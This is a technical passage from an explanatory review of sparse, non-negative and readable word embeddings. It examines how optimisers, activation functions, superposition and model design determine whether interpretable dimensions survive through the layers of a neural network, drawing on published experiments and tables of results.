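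An L1 penalty on E makes the objective depend on the axes again, since rotation changes the sum of absolute values. The builder also has to limit the size of W, for example with weight decay, for the same reason that NNSE limits the length of its dictionary rows.

Adding the penalty to the loss and taking ordinary gradient steps still doesn't produce exact zeros. The penalty's gradient is λ for a positive value and −λ for a negative one, so it moves a value towards zero by a fixed amount at each step and can overshoot. With λ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, that amount is 0.05. If the task gradient were zero, the value −0.06 for "place" would go to −0.01, then alternate between 0.04 and −0.01.

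A projected update takes the ordinary step and then sets every negative value to zero. A proximal update also handles the penalty exactly. It chooses the non-negative vector u that minimises ½‖u − (x − ηg)‖² + ηλ Σuⱼ, where g is the task gradient and η the step size, and the solution is

xⱼ ← max(0, xⱼ − ηgⱼ − ηλ).

The same kind of threshold produces the zeros in NNSE. The table shows "horse" after one step of each method, with λ = 0.5 for the methods that use a penalty.

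| Update | place | animal | food | sport | pet | law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Ordinary step | −0.06 | 1.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| L1 penalty in the gradient | −0.06 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Projected | 0 | 1.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Proximal | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0 |

Under the proximal update, a zero stays at zero unless the task's upward push on it exceeds λ. The push was 0.1 for "food", which stays at zero, and 1.0 for "sport", which becomes active. The vector remains sparse and non-negative throughout training.

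Proximal updates preserve the zeros and signs, but only freezing the embeddings guarantees that the dimensions keep their original themes. The "sport" dimension became active because a higher value reduced the error on one training example. Associating horses with sport is reasonable, but the same calculation could activate "law". Over many steps, a dimension may fill up with words that affect the label in the same way, whatever its theme was at the start.

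### Gradient descent on rotated axes

Suppose training starts from a rotated embedding RE, with weights WRᵀ that compensate for the rotation. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product WE, the update gives

RE − η(WRᵀ)ᵀG = R(E − ηWᵀG),

which is the rotated version of what the original embedding would have become. The weights stay rotated in the same way. Every later step preserves the relation, so gradient descent that starts on unreadable axes follows a rotated copy of the same path and never turns back towards the readable ones. The argument requires RᵀR = I. A matrix that stretches the space leaves the loss unchanged but does change the path.

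Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, gives the corresponding definition for fixed inputs, calling a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if rotating all the training inputs and the test input leaves the distribution of its predictions unchanged. Ng lists networks trained by backpropagation as an example, without proof, provided the starting weights come from a spherically symmetric distribution, such as independent normal values. These networks are invariant because WRᵀ is then as likely a starting point as W. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty isn't invariant.

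When the embedding is frozen, plain gradient descent therefore performs equally well, on average, with readable dimensions and with a random rotation of them, so giving "food" its own axis does not help the network.

An algorithm that ignores the axes can need many more training examples. Ng proved that for any rotationally invariant algorithm there is a problem in which the label depends on a single input, but the number of training examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. For L1-regularised logistic regression, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. In an experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant input, the error of the L1 method stayed low with as many as 1,000 inputs, while logistic regression with a squared penalty approached the 50% error of guessing. The theorem concerns the worst case, and the experiment used normally distributed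 inputs, so neither shows how many more examples would be needed with sparse word vectors. But a label that depends only on whether a word is a food is close to the kind of problem in Ng's theorem.

### What Adam does to the axes

Most large networks train with Adam, which isn't rotationally invariant. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is tiny. After the standard correction for starting the averages at zero, the first step moves each weight up or down by almost exactly η, whatever the size of its gradient. With η at 0.1, "horse" would become (−0.1, 1.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1). Its "food" value, with a gradient of only −0.1, moves as far as its "animal" value, with a gradient of −1.2, so Adam removes zeros even where the task hardly depends on them.

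The direction of a step also depends on the axes. For a gradient of (0.9, 0.1), the first step is at 45 degrees to the first axis, although the gradient is about 6 degrees from it. After a rotation that puts the gradient on that axis, the step follows the gradient.

The earlier evidence on Adam was that a few axes of the residual stream had unusually large values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah measured this with kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. If no axis were special, each feature would point in a random direction, and a token's values would look like draws from a normal distribution. The kurtosis in their ordinary model was far above 3, but randomly rotating the same vectors brought it almost exactly to 3.

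Their models with built-in rotations help locate the cause. When one fixed rotation separated the residual stream from all the layers, the stream's kurtosis was about 3, but the heavy tails remained in the coordinates the layers used for their calculations. When every layer had a different rotation, the tails almost disappeared. The heavy tails seem to build up when many layers share the same coordinates, which fits the researchers' tentative view that Adam causes them.

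Later work adds evidence that Adam contributes to the extreme values. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, which computes the running averages on rotated axes, and reports that this almost eliminates the extreme values. *S2D* (2026), reviewing other studies, reports that excess kurtosis grows to more than 100 under Adam but is much lower under plain stochastic gradient descent.

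Extreme values on an axis do not show that the axis has a meaning. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested for meaning more directly in 12 language models. They matched each target, such as a rating of how strongly people experience what a word refers to through sight or touch, to the single axis that correlated with it best, and then measured the correlation on new data. They repeated the test after a random rotation and after the best rotation they could find.

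The original axes scored slightly higher than random ones. Their correlation with the sensory ratings was 0.054 higher on average, and with ratings of emotional tone 0.032 higher. When the targets were the axes of another language model, the original axes scored 0.27 and random ones 0.25, and the original axes scored higher in all 12 pairs. Between pairs of models that differed only in random seed and data order, the gap grew from about 0.003 to 0.014 during training, so most of it is learned. de Varda and colleagues name the Adam optimizer as one possible source of the gap.

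The best rotation scored far higher than the original axes on the linguistic targets, and one rotation worked about equally well for all 16 linguistic tasks. So a more readable set of axes existed for those properties, but training hadn't produced it. Sixteen tasks cover little of what a language model represents, so the result doesn't show that a rotation could make every axis readable.

### Why hidden units have special axes

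An activation function makes the axes of a hidden layer special, whichever optimiser is used. For example, applying ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so a later weight matrix can't in general undo a rotation made before the activation function. For a ReLU layer, the only changes it can generally undo are reordering the units and multiplying them by positive numbers.

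Rotating the hidden units would change the network, so it makes sense to ask what each unit stands for. Elhage and colleagues call axes like these a privileged basis. But training adjusts the units to improve prediction, and a unit that combines several themes may help more than one that stands for a single theme.

### Why a narrow layer overlaps features

If a network needs most of the themes in a 1,000-dimensional embedding, a layer of 300 units can't give each theme its own unit. Superposition means storing more features than a layer has units by representing them as overlapping directions, and *Toy Models of Superposition* shows when this helps a network.

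Its basic model takes a non-negative input x in which each feature is usually zero, much like a sparse word vector. It compresses x to a shorter vector h = Wx and rebuilds it as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The loss is Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Column Wᵢ is the direction that stores feature i. When feature i alone is active, with a value of 1, it adds an error of

Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

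to every other feature j. Without the ReLU and the bias, the error would be Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)², and any overlap would cost something. A linear model therefore stores only as many features as h has values. With the ReLU, negative overlaps are free, and a negative bias can cancel small positive ones. The cost arises mainly when overlapping features are active together.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works out the smallest case, in which a layer has one value for two features, say "food" and "law". Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The layer can store h = food − law and recover the two as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This fails only when both are active, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only "food" gives an error of p, so sharing the value is better whenever p is below one half. At 5.1%, the average density of NNSE vectors,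 the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.051 without. A ReLU can recover about 95% of each feature's variance from the shared value, but a linear readout can recover at most half.

Trained models behave in much the same way. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with two hidden values on five equally important features, each active 5% of the time. The model stored all five, in directions that formed a regular pentagon. They also found that features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a similar model with 100 features and 20 hidden values, and also describes more superposition as features become sparser.

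The sparsity that makes an embedding readable also lets the next layer overlap its dimensions with little penalty. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with ten features and five hidden units, in a version of their model that also applied ReLU in the hidden layer. When features were active at least half the time, every unit stood for one feature. When they were active 5% to 8% of the time, a range that includes the NNSE average, the best networks stored eight features and every unit mixed several. At 4% or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of units.

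This model tends not to use its hidden ReLU, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on a task that requires it, computing the absolute values of 100 features with 40 units. As the features became sparser, units again went from representing one feature each to representing many. Many mixed units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Their strongest responses would come almost entirely from the main feature, so a word intrusion test, which uses only top words, could make such a unit look more readable than it is.

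How far these results apply depends on the network's input and task. The basic model has to reconstruct every feature, whereas a sentiment classifier can discard most themes and may have more units than it needs. Averaging the words of a sentence also reduces sparsity. The average of 20 NNSE words has an estimated density of 65%, so features would often be active together and there would be much less reason to overlap them.

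Real themes are also correlated, and this changes which ones overlap. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the basic model on passages from Wikipedia. Each of 10,000 words had its own input, set to 1 if the word occurred in the passage and 0 otherwise. They found that overlap can help the model, whereas the earlier account treats it as noise that the ReLU has to remove. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so if they overlap, an active "December" makes it easier to rebuild "Christmas".

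Compressing the 10,000 words to 200 values produced clusters of related words, such as sports terms and names. The clusters weakened with 800 values, but weight decay, which favours smaller weights, brought them back. If classifiers behave similarly, a narrow layer may blend related themes as well as unrelated ones. A blend of "December" and "Christmas" would be easier to name than one of "food" and "law", but the reader still couldn't tell which of the two themes was present.

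Shi and colleagues distinguish superposition from simple rotation, which can be undone. When a layer has more features than units, no rotation can give each feature its own axis. A layer wide enough to have a unit for each feature may still have units that mix features. Shi and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others on networks with at least as many units as features. In these networks, random starting weights sometimes assigned several features to one unit, and a sparsity penalty or noise kept them there.

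## What experiments have measured

Mathematically, a sparse non-negative embedding should lose its zeros and its readable dimensions in the first dense layer of an ordinary network, and training should put little pressure on the network to restore them. No published study appears to have tested this directly by following such an embedding layer by layer through a trained network. Researchers could do so without much difficulty by feeding NNSE or SPINE vectors to a network, recording the density and the share of negative values after each layer, running word intrusion tests on the hidden units, and trying to rebuild the original vectors from each layer's output.

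Subramanian and colleagues wrote in the SPINE paper that they were looking into sparsity at several hidden layers of more sophisticated networks, but left this to future work. Existing experiments cover parts of the question, and most of them start from dense embeddings and examine a single layer.

### Task accuracy and the loss of information

Subramanian and colleagues tested SPINE's vectors on six classification tasks and a word similarity test. For five of the classification tasks, they averaged the word vectors of each text. For the sixth, which was to decide how the words of a three-word noun phrase group together, they joined the three vectors end to end. The classifiers were support vector machines, logistic regression and random forests. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the last row, which gives the rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

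| Task | GloVe | Faruqui's method on GloVe | SPINE on GloVe | word2vec | Faruqui's method on word2vec | SPINE on word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 72.7 |
| Question type | 82.8 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Sports news | 95.5 | 95.6 | 96.2 | 92.8 | 95.6 | 94.0 |
| Religion news | 79.4 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Computer news | 71.7 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
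| Noun phrases | 73.1 | 70.3 | 74.9 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 75.4 |
| Word similarity | 66.8 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 62.8 |

SPINE improved on GloVe in all six classification tasks and on word2vec in three of them. Some of the differences are tiny. The question-type test set has 500 questions, so a difference of one percentage point in accuracy is five questions.

In these experiments, the sparse codes kept most of the information the tasks needed, and sometimes made it easier for a simple classifier to use. But good accuracy here is not evidence that the codes stay readable inside deep networks, because none of the three classifiers passes the vectors through a stack of learned hidden layers.

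Task accuracy is a poor guide to readability even in the embedding itself. On word2vec, the vectors from Faruqui's method beat SPINE's in four of the six classification tasks, although people found only 42% of the intruders in them, compared with 75% in SPINE's. Raising the number of dimensions to 2,000 or more made SPINE's vectors more readable but much worse on the tasks, and lowering it to 500 made them less readable.

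Subramanian and colleagues suggest that SPINE's sparse vectors do well because each dimension captures a salient property, such as being the name of a place. A simpler possible explanation is that they give a linear classifier more weights to fit, since they have 1,000 values per word and the original vectors have 300. Testing the sparse vectors after a random rotation would help distinguish the two explanations. Logistic regression with a squared penalty would make the same predictions after the rotation, but a random forest could do worse because it usually splits the data on one dimension at a time.

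A deep network reads the sparse vectors in the experiment by Sattigeri and Thiagarajan (2016), in *Sparsifying Word Representations for Deep Unordered Sentence Modeling*. They took 300-dimensional GloVe vectors W and trained a mask M with one entry for every word and dimension. The network reads

W ⊙ ReLU(M),

so a negative entry in M sets the corresponding GloVe value to zero and a positive entry rescales it. An L1 penalty on the mask encourages zeros. The network then averages the masked vectors of a text and passes the average through three ReLU layers of 300 units each. In a second version, every mask value is either 0 or 1.

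| Accuracy (%) | Film sentiment, five classes | IMDB reviews | Subjective or objective | Reuters topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging network without a mask | 46.9 | 89.4 | 92.4 | 72.6 |
| Learned mask | 47.4 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 73.7 |
| Mask of zeros and ones | 47.2 | 88.7 | 92.4 | 72.1 |

The learned mask helped a little on all four tasks. The mask of zeros and ones, which removes values but can't rescale them, did slightly worse than no mask on IMDB and Reuters. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from rescaling values rather than removing them.

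Unlike SPINE's vectors, the masked vectors contain many negative values, because the mask is never negative and the remaining values keep their signs from GloVe. On the task of telling subjective from objective sentences, the mask kept a little under half of the values, a far higher density than in NNSE. If each word has half its dimensions active, independently of the other words, the average of five words has a density of about 97%, so few zeros are left before the first dense layer. Sattigeri and Thiagarajan did not examine the hidden layers.

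Sattigeri and Thiagarajan looked at whether the mask made the embedding's dimensions easier to read. The mask can change which words rank highest on each dimension, but it can't rotate the axes. In one dimension picked at random, the top words went from *ballot, ontiveros, candidate, nomination, badge* to *candidate, nomination, laziest, vote, voting*. In another, they went from *voltage, layer, cells, surface, battery* to *easy, i, velocity, provides, functions*, whose common theme is harder to name. They conclude that the mask improves consistency, but they ran no intrusion test, and their own examples are mixed.

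The mask also discards general information about words. In the GloVe vectors, the nearest neighbours of "president" were "vice", "chief", "executive" and "former". After training on sentiment, they were "being", "concerned", "nothing" and "then". Classifying film reviews requires little of this general information, so losing it doesn't show up in the classifier's accuracy.

### How concentrated the hidden layers are

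Erasing units one at a time can show whether a layer relies on a few of them. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes how Li, Monroe and Jurafsky did this with word embeddings and hidden states, measuring how much the probability of each label changed. Information was more spread out in the hidden layers than in the input layer, and more focused on single dimensions in some word embeddings than in others.

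Saphra and Lopez (2019), in *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models*, studied concentration across the layers of an LSTM that predicts the next word. They trained it on 227 million words of English Wikipedia, with 200 values per word in the embedding and 200 units in each of two LSTM layers. Their measure of sparsity for a vector v is

χ(v) = ‖v‖₂ / ‖v‖₁,

the vector's length divided by the sum of its absolute values. It equals 1 when a single value is non-zero and falls to 1/√n when all n values have the same size. With 200 values, the minimum is 0.071, and a vector of random normal values would score about 0.089.

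The vector for "horse" in the toy embedding, (0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0.4, 0), scores 0.76, and the minimum for six values is 0.41. The four hidden values that tanh produced from it earlier, (0.35, 0.01, 0.22, −0.36), score 0.58, and the minimum for four values is 0.50. The score depends on how evenly the values' magnitudes are spread, not on their signs, and a vector with no zeros can score close to 1.

Saphra and Lopez report how concentration relates to word frequency in each layer, which doesn't reveal whether one layer is more concentrated than another:

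- In the embedding layer, more frequent words had more concentrated vectors. Late in training, this correlation was stronger than in the first LSTM layer.
- In the first LSTM layer, the activations also became more concentrated for frequent input words. The correlation rose quickly at the start of training and more slowly later on.
- In the second LSTM layer, the concentration of the activations was unrelated to the frequency of the word the model had to predict. The gradients reaching this layer did become more concentrated for frequent words, and the correlation grew throughout training.

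When the gradient for a word is concentrated, training mainly adjusts a few units for that word. Gradients were more concentrated for function words, such as prepositions, than for content words of similar frequency.

Saphra and Lopez suggest that the concentrated activations in the lower layers may explain the results of Li, Monroe and Jurafsky. Both studies are consistent with information spreading over more units in higher layers. But both used ordinary embeddings, which have no exact zeros to lose, so neither tests what happens to a sparse non-negative input. Concentration also doesn't imply that the dominant units have a theme. Saphra and Lopez mention that a few dimensions may encode word frequency, with large values for common words. Such dimensions would raise χ, but their top words would have only their frequency in common.

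### Sparse codes for hidden layers

In the sentence autoencoders of Trifonov and colleagues, only the vector for the whole sentence is sparse. One method replaces the dense 500-value vectors after training with 2,000-dimensional codes that have at most k non-zero values. The other uses a sparse layer inside the network, trained together with the rest of it.

Trifonov and colleagues tried two such layers. One is the k-sparse layer, which passes on only the k largest values. The other, sparsemax, subtracts a threshold t from every value and replaces negative results with zero,

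pᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − t),

where t is chosen so that the outputs add up to 1. For (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), the threshold is 0.15 and the output is (0.75, 0.25, 0). Sparsemax lets the number of active dimensions vary from sentence to sentence, and of the three methods it is the only one that guarantees non-negative codes.

Coherence is again the similarity among a dimension's ten top sentences. It is calculated as the negative of the distance between their words in word2vec's space, so higher scores are better. A dimension whose sentences had closely related meanings scored around −2 or above. The two right-hand columns show the accuracy of classifiers trained on the film dialogue models' vectors.

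| Sentence vector | Coherence, image captions | Coherence, film dialogue | Question type (%) | Entailment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of sentences | −3.12 | −2.06 | | |
| Dense | −3.00 | −1.85 | 77.6 | 75.5 |
| Sparse coding afterwards, k = 100 | −3.08 | −1.99 | 68.2 | 56.4 |
| Sparse coding afterwards, k = 15 | −2.86 | −1.88 | 70.2 | 59.7 |
| k-sparse layer, k = 100 | −3.02 | −2.01 | 72.8 | 70.3 |
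| k-sparse layer, k = 15 | −2.86 | −1.76 | 76.8 | 72.5 |
| Sparsemax, sharpest setting | −3.25 | −2.01 | 61.4 | 63.0 |

Only very sparse codes were more coherent than the dense vectors. Codes with 100 of 2,000 values active, a density of 5% like that of NNSE, were less coherent than the dense vectors. With 15 active values, the score improved on captions but still fell slightly short of the dense vectors on dialogue.

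Training the sparse layer with the rest of the network reduced accuracy much less than adding sparse codes afterwards. With k = 15, the k-sparse model beat the dense one on two film sentiment tasks, scoring 62.2% against 60.6% on the easier one. The loss was largest on a test of sentence similarity, where the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Accuracy was low for all the models, as Trifonov and colleagues acknowledge, so small differences between them mean little.

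Sparsemax produced sparse, non-negative codes that were less coherent on captions than random pairs of sentences. Trifonov and colleagues attribute this to sparsemax making the values in each code sum to one, so a high value can mean either that a feature is strongly present or that the sentence has few other features. In the same way, normalisation moved "wolf" ahead of "horse" on the "animal" dimension. On film dialogue, sparsemax did comparatively well when the researchers drew ten sentences at random from all those that activated a dimension, so it may be better at marking whether a feature is present than how strongly.

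The same check shows that, in the other models, sentences ranked below a dimension's top ones have little in common. On captions, random active sentences scored −3.01 for the k-sparse model with k = 15, close to the −3.12 for unrelated pairs. The coherence measure also has faults. One dimension collected sentences beginning "there is a", an obvious pattern, but scored −3.47 because the measure ignores such common words.

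A strict sparsity constraint therefore reduced the loss of meaning somewhat but increased the loss of information.

Two studies from 2021 applied sparse coding to the hidden vectors of transformers. One of them, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, treats each hidden vector as a sum of a few "transformer factors" in non-negative amounts, which is close to the NNSE objective. To interpret a factor, it collects the 1,000 word occurrences with the largest amounts of that factor at a given layer. One example compares the top words for one factor at layers 0, 2 and 6. The paper is perhaps the closest existing work to a layer-by-layer study, but it recovers sparse features from a model with an ordinary dense embedding, so it doesn't test whether the dimensions of a readable input embedding survive.

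In *Changing the Basis of Contextual Representations with Explicit Semantics*, Ficsor and Berend (2021) asked whether sparse coding makes it easier to find meanings on the axes of a transformer's output. They averaged the last four layers of BERT and related models and converted the average into sparse codes with 3,000 dimensions, whose values can be negative. The task was to assign each word occurrence to one of 45 broad categories from the dictionary WordNet, such as food nouns or motion verbs.

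Their method measures how differently the words inside and outside a category are distributed on each dimension. If the two groups have means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the Hellinger distance H between them satisfies

H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))),

assuming normal distributions. It is 0 for identical groups and approaches 1 as they separate. With standard deviations of 1, means that are 1 apart give 0.34 and means that are 3 apart give 0.82. The distances, with a sign for the direction of the difference, serve as weights in a sum that turns each word's vector into 45 category scores. The prediction is the category with the highest score, after an adjustment for how common each category is.

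For the version of BERT-base that distinguishes capital letters, accuracy was 65.0% with the dense vectors and 69.5% with the sparse codes. Logistic regression on the dense vectors reached 74.0%. Sparse coding raised accuracy in all 12 model versions tested, by 2.3 to 9.9 percentage points.

The logistic regression score means that the dense vectors already contained the information about categories. The sparse codes made it more accessible to a method that considers one dimension at a time, which suggests that their axes line up better with the categories. But the codes also have about four times as many dimensions as BERT-base, which could account for part of the gain. The result also illustrates that dimensions can keep their meaning without exact zeros. Before computing the distances, Ficsor and Berend removed the correlations between dimensions by multiplying the codes by a matrix that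 is generally dense. This usually destroys exact zeros, but the form of the operation they chose keeps each new dimension close to its original.

### Non-negative embeddings in a small transformer

Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, came closer to the situation of a non-negative embedding inside a deep network. They trained a small BERT-style model to fill in missing words in Wikipedia text. It had two transformer blocks, a vocabulary of 2,000 whole words and 256 embedding dimensions. One version had an ordinary embedding with positive and negative values. In the second, every embedding value passed through a sharp form of softplus,

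ln(1 + e²⁰ˣ) / 20,

which is always positive. It gives 0.035 at 0 and practically nothing at −1, so the embedding could have many tiny values but no exact zeros.

The third version used the same softplus and an additional loss that rewards coherence, meaning that each dimension should respond to words that lie close together. Let rᵢ be the vector of word i and Mᵢⱼ its value on dimension j. The loss gives each word the weight

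vᵢ = Mᵢⱼ² / Σₖ Mₖⱼ²

and computes the weighted average m = Σᵢ vᵢrᵢ. The spread of the dimension is then Σᵢ vᵢ‖rᵢ − m‖². In the toy embedding, a new dimension with equal values for dog and salmon would have a spread of 0.26, and one with equal values for dog and stadium a spread of 0.50. An L1 penalty would treat both dimensions alike, because it depends only on the values and not on which words have them.

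The loss applies the same calculation to each word, so that a word's active dimensions should also resemble one another. Further terms penalise words that no dimension describes well and dimensions that fit no word. Gaukstad and colleagues found that training could artificially lower the loss by pushing some words, such as verbs, far away from all others, which makes the spread within each group look small in comparison. To counter this, they also applied the loss to small neighbourhoods of similar words.

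The experiments measured readability in two ways. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, decided whether the top ten words of each dimension all belonged to one category. A second, independent test compared each dimension's top 20 words with groups of 20 nearest neighbours in the ordinary embedding. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| | Softplus alone | Softplus and coherence loss |
|---|---|---|
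| Dimensions judged readable, out of 256 | 0 | 87.6 |
| Dimensions sharing over half their top words with a neighbourhood | 1.0 | 77.4 |
| Accuracy on missing words | 53.3% | 52.4% |
| Training time per pass through the data | 1.87 s | 3.68 s |

The ordinary embedding reached 52.9%, so making the dimensions coherent lowered accuracy only slightly, though it roughly doubled training time. The result is strong evidence that forbidding negative values does not by itself make dimensions meaningful. The experiment included no version with an L1 penalty or exact zeros, so it does not test sparse non-negative embeddings in general.

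The count of zero readable dimensions for softplus alone also depends on a strict standard. One rejected dimension had the top words scotland, moving, australia, wales, cardiff, ireland, virginia, located, india and pennsylvania, which people would probably call a dimension of places. Gaukstad and colleagues note that nearly all the dimensions trained with the coherence loss would count as readable on a looser standard. They also warn against taking the language model's counts too literally, and no human judges checked those counts.

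The readable dimensions overlap a good deal. In the first training run, Claude accepted 81 of them, including 11 for numbers and eight for years. Several others had labels like "past action verbs". A person could name each of these dimensions but would struggle to explain how they differ.

A second experiment in the same paper provides a comparison with sparsity. Gaukstad and colleagues trained autoencoders on images of the digit 6 at 72 angles and examined the 256 hidden units in the middle. They counted a unit as tuned if it responded mainly to a limited range of angles.

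| Training | Units active per image | Tuned units |
|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 53% | 44% |
| L1 penalty | 20% | 63% |
| Coherence loss | 33% | 100% |

The L1 penalty gave the sparsest code, but the coherence loss gave the most readable one. With two digits, 3 and 7, the coherence loss alone separated the digits in some training runs and merged them in others, and on average only 45% of the units responded mainly to one digit. Adding an L1 penalty raised this to 92% but also increased the reconstruction error. Sparsity and coherence may therefore work best together.

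The autoencoder results show that a coherence loss can shape a hidden layer deep inside a network. But in the language model, Gaukstad and colleagues applied the loss only to the embedding and did not examine the layers above it. They leave applying the loss at several layers to future work. It is therefore unknown whether the dimensions for years or place names remain recognisable after the first transformer block.

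## Designs that carry readable features through the layers

The operations that mix readable dimensions also let a network combine evidence, so any design that keeps features readable gives something up. The simplest designs leave out the hidden layers. Others keep them but block interactions between features or rule out negative weights. A third group makes the hidden units, or a layer just before the output, readable instead of preserving the embedding's dimensions.

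### Stopping at a linear model

Templeton added up the sparse vectors of all the words in a text and trained logistic regression on the sum z. For film reviews, the model computes

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …,

where P is the probability that the review is positive. Each dimension contributes its coefficient times its value, and nothing else in the review changes that contribution. Suppose a review's words add up to 0.02 on the dimension "dreadful", which has a coefficient of −157. The dimension contributes −3.14, enough to turn even odds into odds of about 23 to 1 against a positive review. If "appalling" supplied 0.015 of the 0.02, three quarters of that contribution comes from this one word.

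Ranking the dimensions by coefficient times value explains a single review better than ranking them by coefficient alone. The coefficients are large because the values they multiply are small and mostly zero, and a dimension whose value is zero in a review contributes nothing to it, however large its coefficient.

The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression in classifying film reviews, and questions by the type of answer they need. "Rebuilt" vectors are the dense vectors reconstructed from the sparse codes.

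| Word vectors | Non-zero values per word | Film reviews (%) | Question type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 300 | 85.35 | 84.2 |
| Faruqui's method | 136 | 85.54 | 84.4 |
| Templeton's codes | 127 | 87.51 | 86.2 |
| Rebuilt from these codes | 300 | 85.08 | 81.4 |
| Templeton's sparser codes | 20 | 86.46 | 84.0 |
| Rebuilt from the sparser codes | 300 | 83.00 | 75.8 |

The readable codes did better than the dense vectors they came from, although they contain no information that the dense vectors lack. This is probably because the classifier has about 3,000 weights to fit instead of 300, which may also explain SPINE's gains. So making the vectors readable didn't reduce accuracy here, but only compared with other linear models.

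The 23 largest coefficients for film reviews all belong to words of praise or blame, and the 24th belongs to the formal-sounding "shall" dimension. The coefficients for questions are less clear. For questions whose answer is a person, "poet" (+51) and "songwriter" (+49) make sense, but the largest coefficient is −77 for "wonder". Templeton found that this dimension is active for "how" and "why" but not for "who", and considers the pattern probably noise. A model can also split weight between similar dimensions, such as "dreadful" and "horrible", in different ways and make almost the same predictions, so a group of related coefficients is more trustworthy than any one of them.

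Templeton ran the word intrusion test on the dimensions but not on the classifiers. Nobody tested whether the lists of coefficients helped people understand or predict a classification, and Templeton calls the lack of such a measure an open problem.

A linear model on summed vectors can't handle negation. Whatever its weights, the scores of four short phrases satisfy

score(very good) + score(not bad) = score(very bad) + score(not good),

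because both sides add up the same four words. A sentiment classifier should give the two phrases on the left positive scores and the two on the right negative ones, which would make a positive number equal a negative one. At least one of the four phrases must therefore come out wrong.

### Giving each feature its own channel

A network can apply non-linear functions to readable features without mixing them if each feature passes through a separate part of the network. PatWay-Net, the model in *A machine learning framework for interpretable predictions in patient pathways*, does this with a modified LSTM. It multiplies the matrices W and U in each gate, entry by entry, by masks of zeros and ones:

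sigmoid((W ⊙ M)x + (U ⊙ N)h + b).

With two blood measurements and two hidden units for each, the masks M and N leave these connections:

| Hidden unit | Leukocytes | Lactic acid | Earlier hidden values it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 and 4 |

The remaining steps of an LSTM work element by element, so they don't mix the channels either. Units 1 and 2 depend only on the history of the leukocyte count, however long the sequence gets. A final layer adds up the hidden values, so the prediction is a sum of one term per feature, and a doctor can plot each term as a curve.

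A channel that receives only zeros can still output a non-zero value because of its biases. The design therefore doesn't preserve the input's sparsity, but the dimensions keep their meaning because every hidden value belongs to one named feature.

The researchers tested PatWay-Net on records of patients with symptoms of sepsis at a Dutch hospital. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who went to intensive care above one who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

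| Model | AUC on test data |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.684 |
| PatWay-Net, separate channels | 0.724 |
| PatWay-Net with one interaction | 0.734 |
| Unrestricted LSTM | 0.757 |

The unrestricted LSTM treats fixed facts such as age the same way PatWay-Net does, so the gap of 0.033 between the LSTM and PatWay-Net without interactions estimates how much the masks reduce performance. However, the results varied by about 0.05 between the five rounds of testing, and the interaction made no difference on the validation data. Logistic regression is a weak comparison because it couldn't use the measurements as sequences.

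The curves show what the model learned, even when the learned pattern looks wrong. PatWay-Net's curve for age falls, which means the model predicts a lower chance of intensive care for older patients. The researchers suggest this could be because the patient group was unusually old or because of the hospital's rules for elderly patients. The pattern would have been much harder to spot in an ordinary network.

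Separate channels don't solve the problem of negation. If "very" and "not" share no active dimensions with "good" and "bad", the score is still a sum of terms that don't affect one another, so the equation for the four phrases holds even if each term is nonlinear. The network needs an extra channel that takes both the negation dimension and the quality dimension as input, which is how PatWay-Net adds an interaction.

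Choosing these extra channels would be difficult for a word embedding, because a thousand dimensions form 499,500 pairs and a phrase may depend on three or more dimensions at once. The separate channels would be small. With four hidden values per dimension, the masks would reduce each gate's matrix U from 16 million weights to 16,000. But the hospital data had only a few numerical measurements and 16 types of activity, so they provide little evidence of how well the design would work on text.

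### Non-negative weights

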